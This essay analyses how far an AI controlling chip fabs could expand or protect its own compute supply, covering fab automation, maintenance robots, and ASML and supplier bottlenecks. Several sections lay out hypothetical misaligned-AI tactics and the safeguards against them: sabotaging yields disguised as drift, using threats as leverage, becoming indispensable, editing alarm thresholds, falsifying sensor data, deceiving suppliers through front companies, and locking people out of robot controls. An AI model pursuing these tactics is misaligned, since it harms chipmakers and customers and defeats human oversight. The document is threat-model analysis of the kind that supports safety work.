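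*Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Leeftink, Doll and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on a real machine, in which an algorithm chose 11 settings for an industrial laser that cuts wafers into chips. Technicians made the cuts and measured the results. On bare silicon, the algorithm met every requirement after about three weeks and three wafers. On production wafers, which have many layers of material, its main solution cut 2.81 wafers an hour, a little slower than the expert's 3.01. The team got another solution by changing the weights on the algorithm's goals, and it cut 3.25 wafers an hour but chipped more of the material. The paper's headline gain of 34 percent comes from a version that an expert improved further by hand, which cut 4.03 wafers an hour. Experts usually take two to four weeks to do this job, so the algorithm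 saved skilled labour but not much time.

A recent test of a language model comes closer to the 2023 question. Light blurs fine patterns, so engineers distort the shapes on a mask to make the print come out right. The recipes for these corrections can run to thousands of lines, and a rule that repairs one weak spot may create another. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *VPEvolve*, gave an agent process manuals, tools for examining the layout and ten trials on each of 20 small layouts. After every trial, the agent wrote down what it had learned and used those notes in the next. On average, the worst edge misplacement fell from 18.3 to 5.4 nm on the layer that forms the transistor gates and from 22.1 to 15.7 nm on a metal layer. Bayesian optimization, which could adjust only general settings, reached 17.9 and 21.8 nm.

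The model was fairly small and open, and far weaker than the best now available. Simpler agents with the same editing actions and number of trials did much worse than VPEvolve, so the gain came largely from how the system collected and reused its experience. Commercial software simulated the printing on layouts from an academic 45-nanometre kit, and no one made a wafer. Overall, algorithms and agents now do much of the search for settings, but people still choose the goals, supply the first guidance and check the result on real material.

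### What an AI in control of fab software could change

An AI with operational control of the execution system, the dispatcher and the recipes could decide which lots move first, change settings within the permitted ranges, choose how many wafers the fab measures, and perhaps adjust the alarm thresholds. In an autonomous fab of the kind SK hynix describes, the AI would do all this legitimately every day.

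An AI that wanted more compute could put AI chips ahead of phone chips in every queue, but the finished wafers would still belong to TSMC's customers, and the customers whose orders came late would complain. The AI also couldn't secretly produce its own chip unless someone had made the masks for it. An AI that controls the fab's software can influence how much the fab produces, but it gains compute only if it also controls where the chips go.

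An AI could do harm more easily. By slightly shifting one critical setting, it could lower the yield of a rival's chips, or of chips people want for monitoring AI systems, and make the loss look like ordinary drift. Because fabrication takes months, some flaws would be found only in the final electrical tests, after many more wafers had been through the same step. An AI that wanted working chips for itself would have little reason to damage chips in general, but it might threaten to do so as leverage.

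A misaligned AI could also gain power more slowly, by becoming indispensable. In the 2023 game, the engineers changed only one or two settings at a time in 95 percent of their recipes, because they wanted to know why a change worked. The algorithms changed many settings at once, without explanation. After a few years of such changes, a fab might have thousands of recipes that work well but that no employee understands. The staff could still switch the AI off, but they might struggle to keep the yield up without it.

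Several safeguards limit what the AI could do. Recipe software can reject settings outside a fixed range. In VPEvolve, for instance, an ordinary program checks every edit against a list of allowed commands and limits before anything runs. Fault detection can stop a machine whose sensor readings look wrong. Machines also have interlocks, such as ones that shut off a gas when a door opens, and many of these are hardwired, so no network command can override them. An operator at the machine can also switch it from remote to local control, which prevents the host system from starting it.

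How well these limits work depends on who can change them. An alarm threshold will not stop an AI that has permission to edit it, and fault detection helps little if the AI also controls the sensor data. The false gauge in the etching example would give human engineers the same wrong reading it gives the controller. To detect the error, they would need measurements from equipment the AI cannot access.

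*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes a small laboratory version of this separation. A language-model agent wrote recipes for a real machine that deposits thin films, in this case to make X-ray mirrors rather than chips. The agent reached the machine through 17 software tools in three permission tiers, which the machine's own control program enforced. The agent's notebook account could read and write only its own project. A person entered every measurement that counted towards the agent's score, so the agent could not alter the results before anyone recorded them. Even so, the team found sixteen ways the interface between agent and machine could fail. A fab has far more machines and connections than this laboratory.

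Fabs also have an older weakness, which is that they can't simply install software updates as they come out. An article from SEMI explains that a patch that would be harmless in an office can change the timing or behavior of a production machine. SEMI has standards for the security of fab equipment (E187) and for reporting its security status (E191), and a task force is working to secure the messages that SECS/GEM systems exchange. This work mainly protects a fab against intruders and would do less against an AI that the company had authorized, though a reliable record of who changed what would help people investigate.

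People may also hesitate to use the controls they have. SEMI puts the cost of unplanned downtime at up to $1 million an hour. A manager who suspects a problem with the AI but can't prove it would have to weigh that suspicion against a large and certain loss.

### Why good yield still needs trial wafers

Fab simulators are not nearly accurate enough for an AI to do without experiments. Lam's simulator was sophisticated, but its makers tuned it to match real results only qualitatively. That is enough to compare players in a game, but not to set up production, where an error of a nanometre or two can matter.

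Better models reduce the number of trials. SK hynix has developed one that predicts how the shape of a chip's structures changes during etching, so engineers can test many conditions on a computer and make fewer real chips. But a team leader at the company said in November that each year's products bring new equipment and materials, so a model stays accurate only briefly (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스, 반도체 공정 분석 30배 가속한 비결은 엔비디아 AI*). Experimental data is also scarce during development, when engineers have the most conditions to examine. SK hynix tries to make up for this by training a model on a small amount of data and using it to generate more. The generated data can fill gaps between known results, but it can't reveal an effect that is missing from both the model and its training data.

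*Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling*, a review of the field, makes the optimistic forecast that only a few informative physical runs will still be needed, for calibration and validation. Time is a bigger obstacle than money. Kanarik and colleagues put the cost of an experiment at a little over $1,000 and the usual number at around a hundred for each process. But if a wafer takes three months to go through the whole fab, ten rounds of experiments, each depending on the results of the last, would take two and a half years, however fast the AI thinks. Engineers shorten this by testing many variants at once and by running only the few steps they want to study. An AI could do the same and would probably choose its experiments better, but it would still have to wait for the wafers to be processed.

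Replacing worn-out chips would be easier than developing a new process, because the AI could keep using recipes that already work. But it could not keep conditions in the fab exactly the same, because a new batch of chemicals may behave slightly differently from the last, and so may a machine after someone has opened, cleaned and reassembled it. Fabs run test wafers through a reassembled machine and measure them before using it for products again.

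## Maintenance and unwritten know-how in chip factories

People still do nearly all the work of taking a fab's machines apart and reassembling them before the fab runs test wafers through them. Dover writes in *Transforming semiconductor manufacturing & sustainability by automating preventative maintenance using robotics* that nobody has needed to work at the front of a production machine, where the wafers arrive, since fabs introduced overhead transport in the early 2000s. But there has been "little to no automation" behind the machine, where technicians do the maintenance.

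Much of the work in chip factories is preventive maintenance, which means inspecting, cleaning, calibrating and replacing parts on a schedule, before a machine fails. The same workers also deal with unexpected breakdowns.

### One cleaning job, from stop to restart

In a chamber that etches wafers with plasma, an electrically charged gas, residue builds up on the walls. It makes the machine's performance drift and can flake off onto wafers. Fabs can burn off some of the residue with the chamber closed. Plasma-Therm's *Chamber Cleaning* gives the example of running an oxygen plasma for 20 to 30 minutes after every 10 hours of processing. This removes only part of the residue, so someone eventually has to open the chamber.

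To open a vacuum chamber for maintenance, a technician takes it out of production, pumps out the leftover gas, and locks off the power and gas lines so that nothing can start while someone's hands are inside. The technician then fills the chamber with nitrogen until its pressure matches the room's and lifts the lid. NY Creates' *Cleanroom Tool Maintenance* sets the rules for any job that opens a vacuum system at a research fab in Albany, New York. The rules apply to service engineers, equipment technicians, facility operators, and the suppliers who service the chemical and gas lines. An AI that planned the maintenance would depend on all these people, some of whom work for other companies.

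The industry calls the next step a "wet clean". Technicians once dipped the chamber's quartz parts in acid, but according to nasscom's *Chipmakers Achieve Higher Equipment Availability with WCO*, the only liquid they usually need now is purified water on a lint-free wipe. They also replace worn parts, such as the ring that surrounds the wafer. It can be quicker to swap a dirty part for a clean one and wash the old one elsewhere, so a large fab company uses many parts. TSMC's *A Responsible Purchaser* reports that the company manages 2.6 million clean spare parts a year, or about 7,000 a day.

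Mistakes during reassembly are easy to make and hard to see. A ring that sits slightly too high changes the etch at the edge of the wafer, and unevenly tightened bolts can change the chamber's temperature.

After closing the chamber and pumping it down, the technician tests for leaks by shutting the valve to the pump and watching the pressure. If it rises by 5 millitorr in 5 minutes, the leak rate is 1 millitorr per minute (a millitorr is roughly a millionth of atmospheric pressure). Arizona State University's *Applied Materials P5000 CVD processes and procedures* (2019) requires this test daily on a deposition machine, before it processes any material. Moisture from freshly wiped walls can also cause a high reading, but that rise slows as the walls dry, whereas a leak continues at much the same rate. Experienced technicians can tell the two apart and may have a good idea which seal is leaking.

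Finally, the fab requalifies the chamber. Staff check how low the pressure goes, count the particles that land on test wafers and measure the etch rate. An etching-machine patent from the early 2000s (reproduced by USPTO.report) lists much the same checks. According to the patent, a person had to be there because each stage required judgment from experience. Software could now make many of these judgments from sensor readings. But if the etch rate is wrong because the ring is crooked, someone has to open the chamber and start again.

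A fab could not run for long without this work. If each etching chamber needs to be opened for cleaning once a month and the dates are spread evenly, about a quarter of the chambers would be overdue a week after the technicians left, and all of them within a month. An AI in charge could postpone the cleaning, but more of the chips would be defective.

### Robots built for the job

Lam Research introduced a maintenance robot called Dextro in December 2024. *Lam Research’s Dextro cobot boosts semiconductor production efficiency* (Oitzman, 2024) describes it as an arm on a mobile cart, which a technician docks to a chipmaking machine and then operates remotely. Dextro installs the parts around the wafer's edge more than twice as accurately as a person. It also tightens the sealing bolts, which people get wrong up to 5 percent of the time, and cleans polymer off the chamber walls, which otherwise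 requires a technician in heavy breathing equipment. A job takes Dextro up to 30 minutes and takes two to four times as long by hand. All these figures come from Lam, which sells the robot, but several advanced fabs have bought it.

One Dextro robot can visit up to 100 chambers a month. Lam has more than 100,000 chambers installed worldwide, according to Futurum's *Lam Research Q2 FY 2026 Highlights AI-Driven Demand and Packaging Gains*, so about 1,000 robots could visit every chamber once a month. The number of robots needed is therefore a minor obstacle compared with compatibility. By the end of 2025, Dextro worked with only six types of Lam machine and did only part of the maintenance on those.

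Dextro does some of the technician's skilled manual work but still requires a technician. The operator already works through a computer, so an AI could in principle take over the controls without any change to the arm. The AI would still need someone to move the cart into place and do the steps that Dextro can't.

### Why so few robots work behind the machines

In April 2026 SEMI published a white paper on automating preventive maintenance, based on a 2025 survey, interviews and an analysis of technical trends. According to Shim's summary, *SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation*, the industry broadly agrees that it needs common standards, but the average gap between recognising this need and deploying the results in fabs is more than eight years. Eight years from the survey would be 2033, three years after SK hynix's target for an autonomous fab.

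The white paper also reports that more than 97 percent of component logistics was not designed for robots. A robot may be able to install a clean ring, but the ring arrives in packaging meant for human hands, after a person finds it in a storeroom and brings it over on a cart. Three other obstacles are machines whose layout is awkward for robots, data formats that differ between manufacturers, and maintenance schedules that don't update automatically when software predicts a failure.

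SEMI concludes that the remaining problem is interoperability rather than technology, a natural view for an organization that does much of its work writing standards. Lam's Dextro robot partly supports this claim. Its arm is an ordinary commercial model, and it works because Lam knows its own machines well enough to build tools and docking points for them. A rival would have to develop its robot without that knowledge. But standard packaging and data formats would not enable a robot to diagnose a leaking chamber. The claim is much more convincing for routine jobs that engineers can specify in advance than for repairs.

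Standards would take time even if they were enough. SEMICON Korea's keynote summary *Advancing Autonomous Fabs* describes maintenance automation as "confined to isolated pilot projects". SEMI's Korean working group is starting with parts packaging and the robots that carry parts before it moves on to maintenance itself. The proposal for SEMI's *Guide for Maintenance Robot Communications* (2026) dates only from May. Because fabs keep their machines for many years, a robot-friendly design would at first help only with new machines.

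At an industry forum on September 1, TSMC's chief information officer, Horng-Dar Lin, said that fabs were already highly automated but that much inside the cleanroom still needed upgrading. According to udn's *台積電運用 AI 策略解密 資訊長提下世代機器人應用2關鍵* (2026), Lin suggested that robots could replace machine parts, do precision cleaning, restock consumables and carry out preventive maintenance. They could also move more of the wafers and materials, patrol the site, watch for intruders and detect hazards. Lin presented these as opportunities and gave no dates or numbers, so the list is better evidence of what people still do at TSMC than of what robots do. Lin also called for machines that robots can easily service and for packaging and delivery routes that suit robots, both of which are among SEMI's priorities.

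TSMC is building a central platform to manage both the robots it develops and those it buys. Today, an AI that wanted work done behind a hundred machines would have to get many technicians to do it, and any of them could ask why. If robots did the work, an AI that controlled the platform could command them directly, and perhaps the security patrol robots too. People could also use the platform to stop every robot from one place, provided the AI could not lock them out.

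### What general-purpose robots can do

Robots that can handle packaging and machines made for people would make many of SEMI's standards unnecessary. Most industrial robots can't, because they follow a script or a human operator's movements, as Epoch AI notes. Humanoid robots are supposed to be more flexible, but in March TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, called the acrobatic ones that China makes "useless" and "just for show" (Taipei Times, 2026).

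Google DeepMind has since provided better evidence that robots can do useful work. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. In a pilot on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid called Apollo 2 took loose metal brackets from bins and placed them in trays in the order each car needed. It succeeded 96 percent of the time, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). DeepMind's Kanishka Rao said that eliminating the remaining 4 percent of failures will be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*.

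Sorting brackets is quite like delivering spare parts and not much like rebuilding a chamber. Some of the tests that DeepMind ran on the previous version, released in July, come closer. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives the success rates for the last three tasks in this table:

| Robot task | Success rate | Most similar maintenance step |
|---|---|---|
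| Sorting brackets into trays | 96% | Delivering parts |
| Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% | Removing parts |
| Precise insertion, with two-fingered grippers | 89.6% | Fitting a part |
| Screwing in a light bulb | 36% | Reassembly |

The robot was far better at taking the bulb out than at putting it in. This is a bad sign for maintenance, because reassembly is the part that affects yield. DeepMind reports that version 2.5 succeeds 30 to 100 percent more often than its predecessor, depending on the task. Even doubling the last figure would only bring it to 72 percent.

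Small error rates also compound over a whole job, as they do with yield. If a cleaning took 50 manual steps and a robot got each one right 96 percent of the time, it would finish without an error on only 13 percent of attempts. To reach 90 percent, it would need to get each step right about 99.8 percent of the time. A robot that notices its mistakes can often try again, so the real odds are better, but a screw dropped into a chamber or a scratched ceramic part may require a new part and a longer shutdown.

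General-purpose language models have shown the same weakness in tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, had nine of them write code to control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks, after five practice runs on each task. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. All nine models steered the robot around packages in a warehouse perfectly, but none got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they racked five dishes in total. They managed to lift boxes only by squeezing them between the robot's palms. In a separate trial, seven of the nine broke a dish despite having information that it was fragile.

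Another November test, Robots' Last Exam, used 16 whole workflows based on real jobs. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot làm trọn vẹn* reports that no model completed any of them when it had to control a simulated robot body. With free-floating grippers instead of a body, Claude Fable 5.2 completed five. It also completed 46 of 80 subtasks when each began from a prepared starting point. A wet clean is also a whole workflow, and nobody will set up a prepared starting point for each of its steps.

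These simulations probably understate what the same models could do in a well-designed system. Anthropic found in July that language models mostly fail when they drive a robot's joints directly but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller trained for movement. Laurente-Ticong describes a test on physical robot arms in which better control software, with no change to the model, raised Astra's success at standing bottles upright from 5 of 10 attempts to all 10 and cut the median time from 16.6 minutes to 4.

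Such a combination would suit a fab because language models are strongest at maintenance work that requires little dexterity. On the RoboDojo benchmark, the older GPT-6 Astra struggled with precise movements but did very well on tasks that needed general knowledge, according to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*. A model like this could interpret the results of a leak test and suggest which seal to check long before robots are able to replace the seal.

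### Could an AI learn what the staff know?

Fab technicians also rely on tacit knowledge, or know-how they haven't written down. Cotra and Lee disagree about how much this would hold back an AI. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. The rest of humanity might then take decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular problem.

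Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI systems on this unwritten know-how, since automating the work is profitable. Cotra also argues that AIs may become good enough at learning to manage without it. They would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Cotra first changes the thought experiment by supposing that AIs have worked beside the technicians for years, so the knowledge does not vanish with the people. Lee accepts that some AI might by then hold the information the others need, but doubts that the information would be complete. He also questions the profit motive for automation. He suspects that most routine fab tasks are already automated and asks whether a fab would run much faster without people. Cotra answers that demand for AI chips will push companies to build more fabs, and Lee agrees that this would be profitable. Lam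 also sells Dextro partly as a remedy for a shortage of skilled engineers, so companies have a reason to automate even if it doesn't make any single fab faster.

Some transfer of this kind is already happening. In Berlin, Mercedes-Benz employees who knew the production work taught Apollo robots their skills by operating them remotely, according to Automotive World's *Mercedes-Benz accelerates the transformation of its production network*. Lin said that most of TSMC's AI effort goes into systems that deepen the company's specialist expertise. Together, these cases suggest how companies could capture both a technician's movements and an engineer's reasoning, although neither involves a robot that learned to maintain a chip machine.

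Knowledge about settings is probably the easiest kind to capture. A fab already records its sensor readings, alarms and repairs, and an AI that reads all of them may notice patterns that no single technician has seen. Manual skill leaves much less of a record, and so does a technician's memory of one fault eight years ago. The abstract of the SEMI white paper, in Semiconductor Engineering's *Advancing Autonomous Fabs*, describes current maintenance as "labor-intensive" and "experience-based", which suggests that much of this know-how remains unrecorded.

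Cotra's argument depends on AIs learning any missing know-how by trial and error. Fabs suit this in one way, because every repair ends with objective measurements of leaks, particles and etch rate. But each attempt takes a machine out of production and may ruin parts, and some mistakes only show up weeks later in the yield. An AI that had lost its human staff would also be using up spare parts it might not be able to replace.

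Lee and Cotra also disagree about robot hands. Lee thinks current robots lack the touch and fine control of a human hand and break down too often. Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their "brains" than by their bodies. Recent results partly support her. The roboticist Benjie Holson listed household challenges he expected to be hard for robots, including inserting a key, which he thought would require a sense of force. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson admits he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras alone and enough demonstrations. But *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026), an article in Lee's newsletter Understanding AI, reports that those robots succeeded only 52 percent of the time and usually took four to ten times as long as a person. An AI with no human competitors could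 tolerate slow robots, but not robots that failed at half their repairs.

Lee also points out that designers can compensate for less dexterous hands by improving the machines, for example by fitting bigger knobs. Lin and SEMI want robot-friendly machines, which is much the same idea. With such machines, robots may not need human dexterity to take over most of the maintenance.

Cotra and Lee both rely largely on intuition about fabs, and Lee says he doesn't know the industry well enough to have a strong view on what limits new fabs. Cotra wants someone to map which tasks people and robots do at TSMC and in the rest of the supply chain, and track how that changes. She would also watch how fast robot hands improve and how many humanoids companies make. Lee would look mainly at the number of humanoids, what they cost and how easy they are to repair. He expects cheap specialised robots to take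 over 95 to 99 percent of a job while a person does the rest, so more machines like Dextro would not persuade him.

None of these measures would show whether an AI has the technicians' knowledge. A direct test would have an AI guide people with no fab experience through a wet clean, then compare how often their chambers requalify at the first attempt with veteran technicians' record. Because people would do the manual work, the test would measure the AI's knowledge separately from its dexterity. It should include rare faults and a type of machine that the AI has not seen before. If the novices did nearly as well as the veterans, but only on machines the AI had seen before, Cotra's first reply would hold but her second would not. If they also did well on the unfamiliar type, Lee's estimate of decades would look far too long.

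A fab that reports 99 percent automation may still depend on an expert who handles the last 1 percent, so robots would need a separate test. The fab could bar all human staff from one group of machines for three months, forbid the AI to ask them for help, and then count how many machines still met their specifications.

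## Lithography machines, foundries and materials as limits on expanding chip output

A fab that ran without people could still make only as many chips as its equipment allowed. To expand production, an AI would need more machines, and the hardest to get are the EUV lithography machines that only ASML makes. Some of ASML's suppliers are just as hard to replace.

### How an EUV machine works

An extreme ultraviolet lithography machine makes its light from molten tin. According to the blogger dnhkng in *The Silicon Leash*, the machine fires 50,000 droplets a second into a vacuum chamber, where a carbon dioxide laser hits each one twice. The first pulse flattens the droplet, and the second turns it into a plasma that emits the light.

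Air and glass absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors instead of passing through lenses. One large mirror, the collector, gathers the light from the plasma. Other mirrors direct it onto the photomask, which is a patterned mirror, then shrink the reflected pattern and project it onto the wafer. After printing one small area, the machine moves the wafer and prints the next. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, writes in *Financial performance* (2026) that a temperature change of a thousandth of a degree can have huge effects at this level of precision.

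ASML's *Strategic report* (2026) explains why the wavelength matters so much, using a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD is the size of the smallest feature the machine can print, and λ is the wavelength. NA, the numerical aperture, describes how well the optics gather and focus light. The factor k₁ depends on the process, and engineers try to make it as small as they can. With k₁ at 0.3, the three most advanced types of machine compare like this:

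| Machine | Wavelength (nm) | NA | Smallest feature (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion | 193 | 1.35 | 43 |
| Standard EUV | 13.5 | 0.33 | 12 |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 | 0.55 | 7 |

DUV machines are older than EUV machines and still print most of a chip's layers. A fab can use them for details finer than 43 nm by splitting one pattern over several exposures. This takes more masks and steps and tends to lower the yield, but TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips this way, including Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip of 2020. Canon and Nikon make DUV machines too. An AI without access to EUV could still get chips, but they would be older or more expensive.

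A misaligned AI also would not need many EUV machines just to replace chips that wear out. ASML's standard model, the NXE:3800E, can expose 220 wafers an hour. If, for illustration, it ran 80 percent of the time and each wafer needed 20 EUV exposures and yielded 40 working processors, one machine could handle about 77,000 wafers a year, enough for about 3 million large processors. Some AI chips contain two such processors. Even if this estimate is several times too high, a few dozen machines could replace millions of AI chips a year, as long as someone kept them and the rest of the fab running.

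### Building and servicing the machines

ASML assembles its lithography machines mostly from parts and modules made by about 900 suppliers, and many of these are available from only one supplier. The German company Trumpf makes the laser for the EUV light source, and ASML builds the source itself. Carl Zeiss SMT, also German, is the only supplier of the mirrors and other optics. ASML says that Zeiss's capacity limits how many machines it can produce, and that it would "effectively cease" to be able to do business if Zeiss stopped supplying it for long.

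An EUV machine weighs around 180 tons. An engineer who develops AI models for a Samsung fab in the United States says assembly takes four to five months, or seven to nine including installation at the fab. He says the usual lead time for an order is 12 to 18 months. ASML can shorten the wait somewhat by doing the final tests at the customer's site instead of its own.

In July, ASML (2026) said that it could ship about 65 standard EUV machines this year, which is many more than it sold in either of the last two years:

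| Year | EUV machines | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 44 | Sales |
| 2025 | 48 | Sales |
| 2026 | about 65 | Expected shipments |
| 2027 | about 85 | Planned capacity, up 30% |
| 2028 | about 110 | A further 30%, under study in July |

(The sales figures include a few high-NA machines, two in 2024 and four in 2025. The later figures leave them out.)

Even with these increases, ASML expects to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, according to CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026). ASML broke ground on a large expansion in Eindhoven in September, but the first phase will not be ready until 2029. By July, customers had booked nearly all the EUV capacity through 2027, according to Euronext's *ASML raises 2026 forecast, expands capacity* (2026), and some now want to order for 2030. An AI that tried to buy machines through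 a front company would have to join this queue or outbid TSMC. The 17 EUV machines that ASML sold in the third quarter cost €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each, based on figures in Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

Counting machines understates the growth in capacity because newer machines are faster. ASML (2025) expected its customers to add 30 percent more EUV capacity in 2025 than in the year before, with about the same number of machines. ASML also sells upgrades for machines already in fabs. Many of these upgrades are mostly software and need little downtime, so they might be the quickest way for an AI to produce more wafers, though it would have to get the software from ASML.

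ASML's customers still depend on it after their machines are installed. Around 10,000 customer support employees, including service engineers, work around the clock to keep the machines running, and service and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of the company's sales. Customers can do some of the servicing themselves or hire other companies, but they can't make the most specialised parts. For example, tin debris gradually dulls the collector mirror, and Zeiss is ASML's only source of replacements. An AI that controlled a fab and all its EUV machines would still need Zeiss, or a large stock of mirrors, to keep printing chips.

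With good support, lithography machines last for decades. About 95 percent of the systems ASML has sold in the last 30 years are still in use, and the company plans to keep one model from the early 1990s, the PAS 5500, running until at least 2035. Suppliers have stopped supporting its old electronics, and experienced engineers have retired and taken their knowledge with them, so ASML has had to recover lost documentation, reverse-engineer parts of its own product and redesign circuits. An AI that took over a fab's EUV machines would face a similar job on a far more complex machine, perhaps without ASML's archives. It might do the reverse engineering quickly, but it would still need somebody to make the parts.

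### Foundries, memory, packaging and materials

TSMC's dominance in leading AI chips is part of a wider concentration, and ASML's accounts give some idea of its extent. One unnamed customer provided 23.9 percent of ASML's sales in 2025, and the two largest together provided 38 percent. Dassen describes the foundry market as one "where a single major company leads". Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan and South Korea, where TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix are based, accounted for 63 percent of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026. These sales figures measure spending on equipment, which is only a rough guide to each company's share of leading-edge chips.

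Other companies can buy the same machines as TSMC, but they may not get the same results. dnhkng puts TSMC's yield on its 3-nanometre process at over 90 percent in 2025 and Samsung's at around 50 percent, and attributes the gap to know-how that TSMC has built up over decades. That is probably part of the explanation, but Samsung's switch to a new type of transistor at 3 nanometres, while TSMC kept the old one, may also matter. The yields are also hard to verify and compare, because chipmakers rarely publish them and large chips fail more often than small ones. If the figures are roughly right, an AI that controlled Samsung's fabs instead of TSMC's would get about 44 percent fewer working chips from the same number of wafers. That would be a serious handicap if the AI were racing human competitors, but tolerable otherwise.

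Memory is currently as scarce as processors. Memory prices at the end of 2025 were the highest in at least a decade, and ASML expects its sales to memory makers to grow by 75 percent this year. The newest memory chips need more EUV exposures than older ones, so SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron compete with TSMC for the same machines. An AI that took over TSMC but none of these three memory makers would soon have processors without the high-bandwidth memory they need.

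Advanced packaging, which joins the processor and the memory, is another bottleneck because TSMC does much of it, but the equipment is far easier to make than the lithography machines used to make the chips. Packaging also uses lithography, but for much larger features. ASML's first machine for packaging, shipped in 2025, uses light from a mercury lamp, a decades-old technology. A company with enough money could probably expand packaging capacity much faster than it could build a rival to ASML.

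Fabs also need hundreds of specialised chemicals and gases, and a few countries dominate the supply of some of them. Before 2022, Ukraine supplied about half the world's chip-grade neon, which the lasers in DUV machines use. Russia's invasion disrupted this supply, but chipmakers kept producing by drawing on their stocks, recycling gas and finding other sources. Rare earths might be harder to replace. ASML needs them for the magnets in its machines, and China does 85 to 90 percent of the processing. dnhkng estimates that a new processing plant takes seven to ten years to build and that a fab needs two to three years to approve a new chemical supplier. An AI might get through such a gap if it had large stocks, but might not if it lost its suppliers without warning.

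Many of these suppliers could not stay in business on orders for AI chips alone. The makers of light-sensitive coatings also supply the car, phone and medical device industries, and dnhkng argues that they would close whole product lines if those markets collapsed. An AI that wrecked the human economy could therefore lose its suppliers even if none of them refused to sell to it.

### Few firms to capture, or few firms that can refuse

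Some people conclude from this concentration that an AI might have to gain control of only the few companies that can make AI chips. Others conclude that any one of those companies might be able to stop the AI by refusing to work for it.

The writer Gwern made an early case for the second view in *Slowing Moore's Law*. Gwern was mainly interested in delaying brain emulation, the copying of human minds into computers, and argued that governments could do this by regulating chip fabs. Twenty companies once made chips on the 130-nanometre process, but only five had moved on to 22 or 20 nanometres by 2012, a trend Gwern attributes to costs. Restrictions might push companies to spread production over many small fabs, but Gwern argues that these would be so inefficient that progress would slow anyway. dnhkng applies similar reasoning to a superintelligent AI and concludes that it would depend on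 human cooperation for at least 10 to 20 years, partly because it could not force experts to hand over knowledge they have never written down.

An AI that depends on many companies it cannot replace is at a disadvantage, because its opponents need only one of them to drop out. If it needs 20 such companies, and each independently has a 95 percent chance of continuing to cooperate for a year, the chance that all 20 cooperate is only about 36 percent. Capturing ASML's head office would not change this much, because ASML can't build an EUV machine without Zeiss.

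But the companies might not decide independently. ASML increasingly relies on a few cloud providers and is introducing AI into research, production planning and the diagnosis of faulty machines. It has also bought about 11 percent of the French AI developer Mistral. If its suppliers and customers adopt the same few models, most of the 20 companies could end up using the same misaligned model. That model could then influence orders, delivery schedules and repair priorities at all of them at once, without having to take control of them one by one.

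Suppliers would also have to suspect that an AI was behind an order before they had reason to refuse it. Zeiss will keep making mirrors for any order that looks normal. If ASML suspected a buyer, it could turn the order down at little cost, since other customers are waiting for the machine. It would find it much harder to stop supplying TSMC, which is probably its largest customer. An AI that worked through established companies would therefore be much less likely to be refused than one that set up its own.

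How much a refusal by ASML to deliver machines would hinder a misaligned AI depends on the AI's goal. If deliveries stopped, leading-edge production could soon expand only as far as fabs could increase output from the machines they already had. Fabs could keep making replacement chips until those machines broke down for lack of parts and service. The AI chips already in data centers would not be affected, so a refusal would come too late to stop an AI that could reach its goal in a few months.

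I would be wrong to treat the number of companies as fixed.

 

Elon Musk is building a chip factory in Texas, called Terafab, to supply SpaceX and Tesla. When one owner controls both the fab and the companies that use its chips, an AI has fewer organisations to persuade or deceive. But Terafab is still an ASML customer, and ASML has taken its needs into account in planning new capacity.

In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three ways AI could speed up its own progress: improving AI software, improving chip technology and producing more chips. They expect rapid growth through software alone to concentrate power in one company or country, and growth through all three to spread power across many countries and industries, because chip production is already spread across them. A misaligned AI that wanted to expand its compute this way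 would have to deal with all of these countries and industries, or control the systems they use.

### A fab engineer's estimate of how fast output could grow

The Samsung engineer also expects that an AI able to do all digital office work at ten times human speed would raise growth rates in chip production by only 20 to 30 percent over the next two to three years, even if capable humanoid robots came with it. SEMI projects that leading-edge capacity will grow by 14 percent a year. Under his estimate, that rate would rise to between 16.8 and 18.2 percent.

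The time that capacity takes to double at a yearly growth rate g is ln 2 / ln(1 + g):

| Scenario | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| SEMI's projection | 14% | 5.3 years |
| With AI, low estimate | 16.8% | 4.5 years |
| With AI, high estimate | 18.2% | 4.1 years |

After three years, fabs would have only about 8 to 11 percent more capacity than without the AI.

Most of his reasons involve work that faster thinking does not speed up. ASML's suppliers need time to expand, and their precision work can't be rushed. Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength, and some faults in new equipment appear only after it has run for weeks or months. Engineers have to send real wafers through the fab to raise the yield. He expects robots to add little because fabs are already automated apart from maintenance and repair, and because a robot that fitted the wrong seal could cause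 enormous losses. He doesn't consider the shortage of technicians a hard limit, since quick courses for beginners take only 8 to 10 weeks and AI could improve the training.

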